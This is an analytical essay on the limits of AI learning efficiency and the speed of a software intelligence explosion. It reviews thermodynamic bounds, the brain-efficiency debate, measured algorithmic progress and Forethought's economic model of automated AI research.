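He tested the theory on a simulated network with 1,510 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits, and learning failed when the heat fell below roughly kT per parameter. But the theory leaves out attention, which transformers depend on, as well as the energy needed to hold the weights in place and move data in and out. The table also omits that a trained digital model can be copied using almost no energy, whereas each spring network would need its own training.

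Some researchers are designing hardware that would operate closer to these limits. Thermodynamic computers use thermal noise as part of the calculation, whereas ordinary chips have to overpower it. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (Whitelam, 2025) simulates one trained to classify images and estimates that it would use over 10 million times less energy than a digital computer. *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (Whitelam, 2026) reports a simulation that came within 40% of the thermodynamic limit without losing accuracy, on a task that a simple neural network can also do. If real devices behave like these simulations, engineers could get far more learning per joule while still training by gradient descent.

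### Limits with no joules in them

Physicists also use thermodynamic ideas to describe the path that training takes, and the results are easy to mistake for limits on energy. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, start from the fact that gradient descent does not retrace its steps. If the loss is θ²/2 and the learning rate is 0.1, a step from θ = 1 leads to 0.9, but the same rule run backwards from there leads to 0.99. They show that gradient descent with learning rate η behaves approximately as if it were minimising

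L + (η/4) ‖∇L‖²

so it drifts towards places where gradients are small. The extra term is proportional to an entropy production that Ziyin and colleagues define with an invented "virtual temperature". It says something about the update rule but nothing about how hot a chip gets.

Kobayashi and Dechant (2026), in *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics*, derived a maximum rate at which SGD's parameters can gain information about the source of the data. They quantified that information as Fisher information, which here measures how precisely one could infer the true slope of a line from the learner's estimate. Their simplest test used batches of 100 examples, with an input variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. At its peak, SGD gained 100 × 1/0.25 = 400 units per step, exactly the amount in a batch of fresh examples.

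No update rule could have taken in more from that batch, but SGD with a constant learning rate took in less from later ones. By their formula, its total levels off at about 80,000 units, the amount in 200 batches, while an ideal learner would keep adding 400 per batch. This agrees with Bottou and Le Cun's result that SGD needs a shrinking learning rate to match a learner that stores every example. Both results concern learning per example on simple problems, close to the solution.

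Thermodynamic reasoning can still suggest better update rules. In *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models*, Hnybida and Verret (2025) looked for the training method that wastes the least work in a fixed time, for models that assign lower energy to more probable data. They arrived at natural gradient descent, a second-order method that researchers already knew. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) derives a minimum entropy production for learning within a given time, but its argument implies that this minimum does not restrict what the learner can eventually reach.

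### Is the brain near the limit?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell claimed that, among computers of the same general kind, the brain is on the Pareto frontier for speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth. He argued that if the brain is near the practical limits, an AI that merely matches it will have used up most of the possible improvement, leaving little for a sudden takeoff.

A writer called DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), disagreeing with Cannell partly over how much energy a reliable bit needs. Cannell had argued for about 1 eV, some fifty times Landauer's minimum, because thermal noise would too often flip a bit held with less. With 0.1 eV a switch fails about 1% of the time, and with 0.02 eV almost half the time. DaemonicSigil accepted that a device may need about 1 eV to hold a bit, but pointed out that the device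 can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell answered that ordinary computers and brains lose all of it as heat.

They also disagreed about synapses, the connections between neurons. Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier, which needs many small charge carriers to average out random fluctuations. He estimated that matching the precision of an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 eV. DaemonicSigil replied that no physical law requires the multiplication to be analogue. A digital multiplier has 16 input bits, and erasing them takes less than 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Cannell objected that this ignores the gates and wires inside any multiplier that engineers could build. Ordinary circuits cannot get down to 0.32 eV because they erase many intermediate bits, but a thermodynamic minimum does not depend on what engineers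 can build today.

Wiring was Cannell's other main reason for thinking the brain could not use much less energy. DaemonicSigil answered that moving a bit takes no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell agreed that light can carry signals with little loss, but considered optical parts too bulky for the short connections on a chip and superconducting wires impractical. DaemonicSigil noted that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

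By this point they were arguing about engineering. When a commenter complained that the phrase "thermodynamic limits" misled readers, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation". His own figures suggest that the two kinds of limit are far apart. A brain that uses 20 watts for thirty years consumes about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules. If it does the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOPs in that time, it gets 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about fifty times as many as present chips but 60,000 times below Forethought's limit.

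Specialists interviewed by the foundation Open Philanthropy also thought the brain was far from the thermodynamic limit. The physicist Jess Riedel considered it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near that limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Neither remark refutes Cannell's narrower claim about conventional computers.

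That claim became the subject of a contest. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, the organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, found Cannell's answer to DaemonicSigil persuasive because the original claim had explicitly excluded exotic computers. More than a hundred technical comments followed. In July 2023, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced prizes of $150 each for Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Steven Byrnes. Gietelink Oldenziel described himself as a layman and judged only whether entrants had added new and substantial technical arguments.

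The most damaging arguments were about wires. Cannell pictured a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use some energy to copy a bit from the one before. Byrnes replied that the voltage along a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises almost everywhere at once. Its parts never hold separate bits, so the signal doesn't erase any as it passes.

Erdil suggested checking Cannell's minimum of about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre against a real cable, and another participant did so for 100 metres of coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in, 0.906 watts are lost as heat and 0.094 watts arrive, enough to carry up to 160 billion bits per second. At that rate, the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. This refutes the minimum as a general law about wires, but it does not show that chips could do as well, because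 the cable is far thicker than any wire on a chip. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit does not apply to a computation that keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, replacing two numbers a and b with a and a + b erases nothing, because subtracting a from the sum recovers b. Computers built from such reversible steps could in principle exceed Forethought's limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. D'Ambrosia and colleagues note that reversible algorithms exist for linear regression and SGD, so learning does not have to erase data.

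Building the hardware is much harder. Michael Frank, a leading researcher in the field, explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that reversibility can require extra overhead, so designers must find the point where the energy saved outweighs it. He estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. Cannell takes this neglect as a sign that such machines are far off, which is reasonable if the question is what an AI could do within weeks. But because so few people have tried, the neglect is weaker evidence about what a large research effort by AI systems could achieve.

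### Calling the limit physical

Cannell discussed hardware because he was responding to a scenario in which an AI on ordinary chips rewrites its code, becomes far more efficient and then uses nanotechnology to build better computers. The last step is harder if conventional hardware has little room left to improve. In Cannell's formula for the power of an intelligence, thermodynamics limits h, the number of FLOPs per joule, but not s, the intelligence per FLOP, which a better learning algorithm would increase.

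A commenter under DaemonicSigil's post made the same objection, that rewriting code has nothing to do with the thermodynamic efficiency of the machine that runs it. *Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves out software efficiency. Cannell called his argument about software "softer and less quantitative", and based it largely on his earlier prediction that simply scaling up neural networks would work. He also reasoned that if evolution produced efficient hardware, it probably produced efficient software too. Like Yudkowsky's opposite inference, this is a guess about evolution that more accurate measurements of the brain's heat would not settle.

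The word "physical" can therefore make a limit on software sound firmer than it is. Forethought also refers to "effective physical limits" for software, but bases that estimate on a comparison with human learning, not on thermodynamics. Efficient hardware can also run a very inefficient algorithm. Suppose a chip at Forethought's limit had to find the ten relevant bits out of a hundred in the parity problem, with each step using as much energy as one FLOP. Testing every possible set would use about 10⁻⁵ joules, while Gaussian elimination would use about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules.

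## Where else could a self-improving system gain?

Suppose nobody ever finds a better update rule than today's. Plenty would still be open to improvement, because the proof that the posterior is the best possible update compares only learners that share a prior, see the same data and face the same penalty for mistakes. It also ignores how much computation a model uses when it answers a question, and how efficiently its code runs. An AI working on its successors could change all five:

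| What could change | Why this needs no better update rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | It acts as the prior | Replacing an older network design with a Transformer |
| Data | The proof takes the data as given | Filtering web text, or generating practice problems |
| Objective | The proof concerns the prediction of given outcomes | Rewarding correct solutions instead of likely next words |
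| Computation at run time | A trained model can search or reason before it answers | Looking ahead in a board game |
| Low-level code | The same calculation can finish sooner on the same chip | Rewriting a matrix multiplication |

Cannell expects little from a better architecture. He thinks a large, flexible network learns most of its own wiring, so its initial layout shouldn't matter much. In the comments under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, someone pointed out that an Einstein does far more science than an average person without using more FLOPs. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates such differences, because the winner of a scientific race gets most of the credit. He also thought human ability levels off at the top. About 100 billion people have lived, and he saw no sign that any of them was ten times as able as John von Neumann. This may be evidence about the limits of human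 brains, but because they all share one basic design, it is little evidence about what a different design could do.

### Learning Go from its rules

In some tasks, computation can replace outside data entirely. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces four stones loses, because any move leaves a pile the opponent can clear. A player who faces eight loses too, because the opponent can always reduce the pile to four. Anyone who knows the rules can work this out without seeing any games.

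The rules of Go determine the best moves in the same way, but Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to work through. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero, which finds good moves with a feasible amount of computation. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program then examines possible continuations, concentrating on the moves with high probabilities, and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. After each game, gradient descent adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the moves the search chose and its estimates better match the actual result. The next search starts from these improved probabilities and estimates, and the cycle repeats.

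Search also helps after training has finished. DeepMind measured this for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The network alone was rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, but with search the same network reached 5,185. A player rated 2,130 points below an opponent would expect to win about one game in 200,000.

Yudkowsky cited AlphaZero to show how far software can surpass people, saying it passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replied that it had no advantage over the brain in how much it learned per example. It played more than 20 million games of Go in training, whereas someone who played ten a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. This is a fair point about data efficiency, but AlphaZero generated those games itself, so it needed only computation to get them.

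Cannell's other reply was that Go is a very simple environment. A tiny program can predict exactly how any move changes the board, so a small, fast network is ideal and most of a brain's capacity would be wasted. He argued that the real world is so much more complex that larger networks keep making better predictions, and that training them takes far more data and computation than AlphaZero needed. A commenter objected that AI had also beaten the best human players at Dota 2, a video game far more complicated than Go. Cannell considered it only marginally more complicated, because one core of a cheap processor can simulate it perfectly, and suggested driving as a better test.

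AlphaZero's method therefore depends on practice that is easy to repeat and gives reliable results. Mathematics and programming partly meet this condition, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests. Most jobs don't. One objection to a fast intelligence explosion is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this and other bottlenecks, and concludes that they would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

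### How fast have algorithms improved?

Researchers usually express improvements in training methods as a multiplier on computation. If a new method needs 10 FLOPs to do what took 30 before, training efficiency has tripled. In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, or risen 2.8-fold a year. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

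A later estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute F:

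C = k ln F + b

The constant k describes how much capability extra computation buys, and b describes the quality of the method. Models of different sizes trained with the same recipe share the same b, so comparing them gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

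e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 gave a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of about 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and about 20-fold. A lower k means that extra computation seems to add less capability, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods.

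The two estimates also measure different things. The 2024 study measured how accurately models predict the next word, whereas the benchmarks test skills such as mathematics and programming, which developers can improve by changing the data or the objective. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The acceleration began months before the first reasoning models, so they can't fully explain it, but every model that advanced the frontier after autumn 2024 was a reasoning model. Another estimate is that switching to reasoning helps about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although each answer then takes much more computation.

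Other estimates track the cost of running a model of a given quality. Distilling large models into small ones can reduce that cost even if training from scratch becomes no more efficient.

### One invention, many years of gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. New activation functions and ways of encoding word order helped a little, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size, and the choice of optimiser helped more, but each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

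The gains also overlapped. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. An AI that found ten improvements of 20% each therefore could not count on the sixfold gain they would give if multiplied.

To account for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and fitted a curve to each set of results:

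| Architecture | Loss above the unavoidable minimum, after C FLOPs |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. On these curves, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies that advantage by about 2.4. The gains from small refinements made to Transformers since 2017, and from replacing SGD with Adam, barely grew with scale.

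A better balance between model size and data also helped large models substantially but made little difference to small ones. In an influential 2020 paper, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their formula, a hundredfold increase in compute meant about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. The "Chinchilla" researchers showed in 2022 that both should grow about tenfold.

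Extrapolating to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues attributed the total gain as follows:

| Change | Gain in training efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

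This still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small inventions. The total is also very uncertain, because none of the Transformers had more than about 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be as low as 485-fold or as high as about 36,000-fold. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned Transformers.

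If the analysis is roughly right, much of the measured progress came from using one invention, the Transformer, at larger scales. A developer who trained the same kind of Transformer with more compute every year would seem to make rapid algorithmic progress compared with an LSTM, but none compared with last year's Transformer. Measured rates of 3-fold or 6-fold a year are therefore poor evidence that researchers, or AIs doing their work, keep finding improvements of that size.

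This makes self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. An AI could then discover an excellent algorithm but gain little from it until someone built more data centres. It might also fail to recognise that the algorithm is better, because a design that is better at large scale can look mediocre, or even worse than the alternatives, in a small test.

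However, a single change of architecture produced a 352-fold gain, while the update rule improved by less than a factor of two over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on rare new architectures. Sudden gains would then be possible but hard to predict from the pace of small refinements.

### Better text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models with improvements in data. They took publicly available training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every combination, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest recipe was for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the newest was for OLMo-2. The text ranged from pages linked on Reddit to a collection filtered by a classifier trained to recognise useful material.

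With 10¹⁹ FLOPs of training, the best text made training 12 times more efficient and the best recipe made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it about 15 times more efficient over six years, or 1.57 times a year. This is less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give, because the improvements overlapped, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

Text quality may matter less for larger models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and benefits greatly from careful selection, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and reducing memory requirements. Their experiment was too small to capture this. It also relied mostly on different selections from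 the same archive of web pages, and the gains from repeatedly filtering a fixed archive are limited.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reached a similar view from a much rougher calculation. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better-optimised code for 2.5 and better training text for 8. He did not test these guesses, and he says he has no experience training language models.

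If better training text was the largest source of gains, a self-improving AI could keep improving without changing the update rule. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that many past improvements in data look like ones that automated researchers could find by training a model on each version of the text and comparing the results. This would require a lot of computation but no new theory.

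Better algorithms may also be starting to matter more. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of more data and larger models. By 2025 he saw signs of change, including successful reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and the spread of Muon. But he thinks reinforcement learning started to work partly because better data had made models good enough to solve some problems by chance, which gave the training something to reward. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress might come from better data, but notes that changing the assumptions could shift some estimates nearly tenfold.

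### Faster code

Developers can also make the same training run finish sooner. According to Byrnes, optimising a hastily written training program might make it 20 times faster, and months later developers might still find another threefold gain. But these gains are limited on any given hardware, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a stored number cannot take up less than one bit.

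He suspects that some estimates of algorithmic progress count such work twice. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that improvements were making training about four times more efficient each year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and communication between them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers raise it back to 60%, they have achieved a 1.5-fold gain, but the company is no more efficient than before it bought the chips. Anyone who counts that gain as algorithmic progress and also counts the new chips as growth in computation has counted the same improvement twice.

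A public contest to train a small language model shows how the different kinds of change compare. Keller Jordan, who also led the work on Muon, began it in 2024. Entrants try to reach a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips. In under six months, the record fell from 45 minutes to about 5:

| Kind of change | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Retuned learning rate and a newer way of encoding word order | 1.4-fold |
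| Muon and refinements to it | 1.4-fold |
| Other changes to the network, its attention and the training schedule | 3.3-fold |
| Faster code, lower-precision numbers and sharing Muon's work between chips | 1.3-fold |

Installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the program used, made training 9% faster. The new optimiser helped, but changes to the network helped more. However, the contest uses one small model, so some of the tricks may not work at larger scales.

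AI systems already make improvements of this kind. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests determine which ones to keep. AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. The calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

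Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Its models achieved a speedup of about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. The starting code is unoptimised, so the test measures how well a model can do engineering work that skilled programmers already know how to do. Anthropic's engineers have spent years optimising the code for its large training runs, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely. However, a model that is good at this work could help test new architectures sooner, because each new design needs its own fast code.

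### A different kind of algorithm

Byrnes agrees with Cannell that present methods have limited room for improvement. He thinks researchers working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best their approach can do with their data and hardware. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the better balance of model size and data, changes to the core learning algorithm improved language-model training less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year.

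Yet he expects a sudden takeoff. He believes that a different approach, closer to the way the brain learns, will eventually replace language models. If researchers soon reach the ceiling of any approach they try, they would soon reach this one's too, and he thinks it would be far higher. In a 2025 essay subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", he argued that such a system could arrive with little warning. It would not depend on human-written data for its abilities, and an efficient version would need very little computation to train from random parameters to human-level intelligence. Researchers could therefore test new versions much faster than with language models.

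The strength of this argument depends on how much computation a brain-like algorithm would need. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, or 10²³ over some thirty years, and that a high-end chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand chips could therefore do this much arithmetic in little more than a day. But most of a brain's connections are inactive at any moment, and chips are bad at skipping inactive ones, so he puts the brain's equivalent in FLOPs at about 10²⁵. That would take the same thousand chips nearly four months. Memory could be an even tighter limit, since he estimates that each chip can fetch only about 10¹² values a second. If every synaptic operation needed a new value from memory, the run would take about three years. Byrnes's scenario therefore requires an algorithm that suits chips much better than a direct copy of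 the brain, and nobody has demonstrated one.

Cannell's opposing case also has a gap. One critic complained that his argument about software never establishes a limit for general reasoning. It shows that human vision needs very few sequential steps, then moves on to the success of deep learning. The critic found his argument about hardware more complete, since it at least tried to show that no device could greatly outperform the brain by certain measures.

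Cannell's post offers a statistical argument that each year of smooth progress without a vastly better design makes it less likely that one is within easy reach. The size of the drop depends on how thoroughly people are looking. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that such a design exists, and that researchers would have a 5% chance of finding it each year if it does. After ten years without success, the probability that it exists falls to 37%. If the yearly chance of finding it is only 1%, the probability falls just to 47%.

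The search for better designs has also been narrow. A commenter on Cannell's post observed that the success of Transformers had drawn nearly all the attention and money to them. Few people can get enough computation to test an unfamiliar design at the scale where it might show an advantage. The commenter expected artificial researchers, with no careers or reputations to protect, to explore many more directions. If so, years of human failure to find a better design would be weaker evidence about what AIs could find.

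## How far and how fast could software improve before a limit?

Years without a better design make it less likely that one is easy to find, but they don't show how much better it could be. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how far software could improve before reaching a limit, and how fast AI might bring about that improvement. They count everything that improves AI except extra computation as software, so their estimate includes better data, architectures and update rules. They measure improvement in training efficiency, which is learning per FLOP.

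### From the first automated researcher to the brain

The estimate starts from an AI that can do all of an AI company's research. By definition, it could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought assumes that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOPs, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest company could use to train a model by the end of the decade.

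The paper assumes the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person uses about 10²⁴ FLOPs to become an expert. The AI would need 10,000 times as many, so its training efficiency could improve by four orders of magnitude before matching that of a human lifetime of learning. Forethought widens this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

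That much uncertainty is reasonable. Cannell's figure of 10²⁵ FLOPs for the brain would make the gap one order of magnitude smaller. The comparison also leaves out the computation that went into evolving the brain's starting design.

### Beyond the brain

Forethought then lists ways in which learning could become more efficient than the brain's:

| Source of improvement | Reasoning | Guessed gain |
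|---|---|---|
| More data | The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in thirty years | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| More relevant data | A human expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better data | AI could learn from excellent explanations and superhuman demonstrations | 3 to 300-fold |
| Fewer biological constraints | Brain signals are slow, synapses learn only from nearby activity, and the brain cannot reuse the same weights in different places | 3 to 100-fold |
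| Human variation | A design could combine the mutations that make some people more able | 3 to 10-fold |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome holds only about 10⁹ bits | 3 to 30-fold |
| Coordination | Copies could share their internal activations instead of talking | 3 to 10-fold |

Multiplying the lower guesses gives about a 7,300-fold improvement, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the upper guesses gives 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected some double counting, so it reduced the upper end to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to match the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

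It did not make the same reduction at the lower end, although gains can overlap there too, as Gundlach and colleagues found with past improvements to language models.

The largest item, more data, relies on the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, two million times as many data points as a brain receives. A smaller network with more data could then match the brain using less computation, and one calculation for the paper put the saving at 4.5 orders of magnitude. Taken literally, this means a network with half a billion parameters, trained on ten billion tokens, would match a person. Developers have trained many larger models on more text, and those models fell far short of a person. The brain evidently doesn't follow the Chinchilla curve, and nobody knows how much more efficient extra data would make it.

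The list still helps in judging Cannell's argument. The three items about data account for about half of the orders of magnitude at the lower end and 8.5 of the 14 at the upper end, while a fundamentally better learning algorithm adds only 0.5 to 1.5. If Cannell were right that no such algorithm exists, the other items would still leave between 3 and 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, before the reduction Forethought applies.

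The item on biological constraints is harder to interpret because current AI systems already reuse weights and update distant parts of a network together. Yet Forethought expects the first automated researcher to learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, so either these advantages are small or the brain has advantages that outweigh them.

Forethought also distinguishes between getting more capability from a fixed amount of training and reaching a fixed capability with less training. Its estimate is for the first. The second could have much less room to improve, because nobody could train a human-level system with only the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

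### Is there any evidence about the limit?

In the LessWrong discussion *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a commenter asked why better data should yield at most a 300-fold gain rather than a 3 million-fold one. Known physical limits barely restrict the answer. The commenter saw "no evidence—not even informal argument" about the limit that determines how big an explosion would be, and worried that readers would mistake the paper's formal presentation for evidence.

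Davidson replied that he had asked various people how learning could become more efficient than it is in the brain and how large each gain might be, and that others had then reviewed the answers. He called the estimates of the limit "especially speculative". The estimate for a better learning algorithm was the least grounded, because it covered all the improvements nobody had thought of. He also agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than his range.

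But he didn't accept that the paper contained no evidence. It estimates the gap between the first automated researcher and the brain, and it compares ten orders of magnitude with past progress in machine learning, where gains have been much smaller. The largest training-efficiency gain the paper cites is about two orders of magnitude in three years, for models as capable as GPT-2.

The estimate is therefore better supported up to the brain's efficiency than beyond it. Human experts show that a physical system with a suitable starting design can learn using roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs. The further four to ten orders of magnitude have not been shown to be possible by any existing system, and nothing in the paper rules out improvement beyond that range.

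### A model of the speed

To estimate how fast AI could cover this distance, Forethought uses a standard economic model of research. Let S be the level of software, L the intellectual labour that goes into improving it, and C the computation available for experiments. Leaving out some constants,

dS/dt = R^λ S^(1−β)

R = L^α C^(1−α)

The exponent λ is less than 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The parameter β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and α is the share of research input that comes from labour rather than experiments.

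AI does all the research in this model, so better software means more labour from the same chips, and L is proportional to S. The stock of chips, and with it C, stays fixed. Substituting these into the equations gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λα − β)

If λα is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. The ratio of the two is the return to software research:

r = λα/β

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought's central guesses are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. It considers any r from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible.

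These values come partly from evidence in computer vision, where each doubling of the number of researchers came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used evidence of this kind to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The later paper adjusts for scarce computation, AI becoming smarter, and the easy improvements that earlier systems will already have made.

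Without a limit, any r above 1 would make software infinitely good in a finite time. Forethought therefore assumes that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. If the limit is D doublings away at the start, then after n doublings

r = r₀ (1 − n/D)

where r₀ is the starting value. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p = λα, or 0.3 in the central case. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, which happens after D(1 − 1/r₀) doublings. With r₀ = 1.2, that is one-sixth of the way to the limit on a logarithmic scale.

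### What a nearby limit would change

These formulas show what would follow if Cannell's view applied to all software and the limit were close:

| Starting r | Orders of magnitude to the limit | Total gain when acceleration ends | Fastest pace, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11 | about 70-fold | 1.1 times |
| 1.2 | 1 | about 1.5-fold | 1.01 times |
| 3.6 | 11 | about 90 million-fold | 16 times |
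| 3.6 | 1 | about 5-fold | 1.3 times |

Eleven orders of magnitude are 36.5 doublings. Forethought's program instead uses 11 years of progress at four doublings per year, or 44 doublings, which raises the gain from 70-fold to about 160-fold. This difference matters little compared with the uncertainty in r.

With r at 1.2, progress barely accelerates even if the limit is far away. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. In the model's formula for this jump, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together these make progress about 15 times faster. Forethought had earlier asked five AI researchers directly, and their answers implied a speedup of about 10 times. The paper uses a more conservative median of 8, with a range from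 2 to 32.

Even with a nearby limit, a software explosion would be fast, though small. Forethought assumes that software has recently been doubling every three months. At eight times that pace, it would double every 11 days. If the limit were only one order of magnitude away and r started at 1.2, then by the same formulas software would still improve eightfold in about 40 days, instead of nine months at the old pace, and then almost stop.

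Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn at random from its ranges. In about 60% of runs, AI made more than three years' worth of progress within a year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. These are years of progress from hardware and software combined. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of combined progress require six years' worth of software improvement.

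The steady fall of r is a guess. Returns might stay high until software is close to the limit, or they might collapse much earlier because further gains need enormous experiments. Davidson said in the LessWrong discussion that r had a good chance of falling below 1 somewhere along ten orders of magnitude, even if it started above 1. In that case, AI research would slow down while large improvements were still possible.

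### When experiments are scarce

An AI company needs chips to test ideas, and automation doesn't give it more chips. Forethought's formula lets labour make up for scarce computation without limit. With α = 0.5, 900 times as much labour gives 30 times as much research input R on the same chips.

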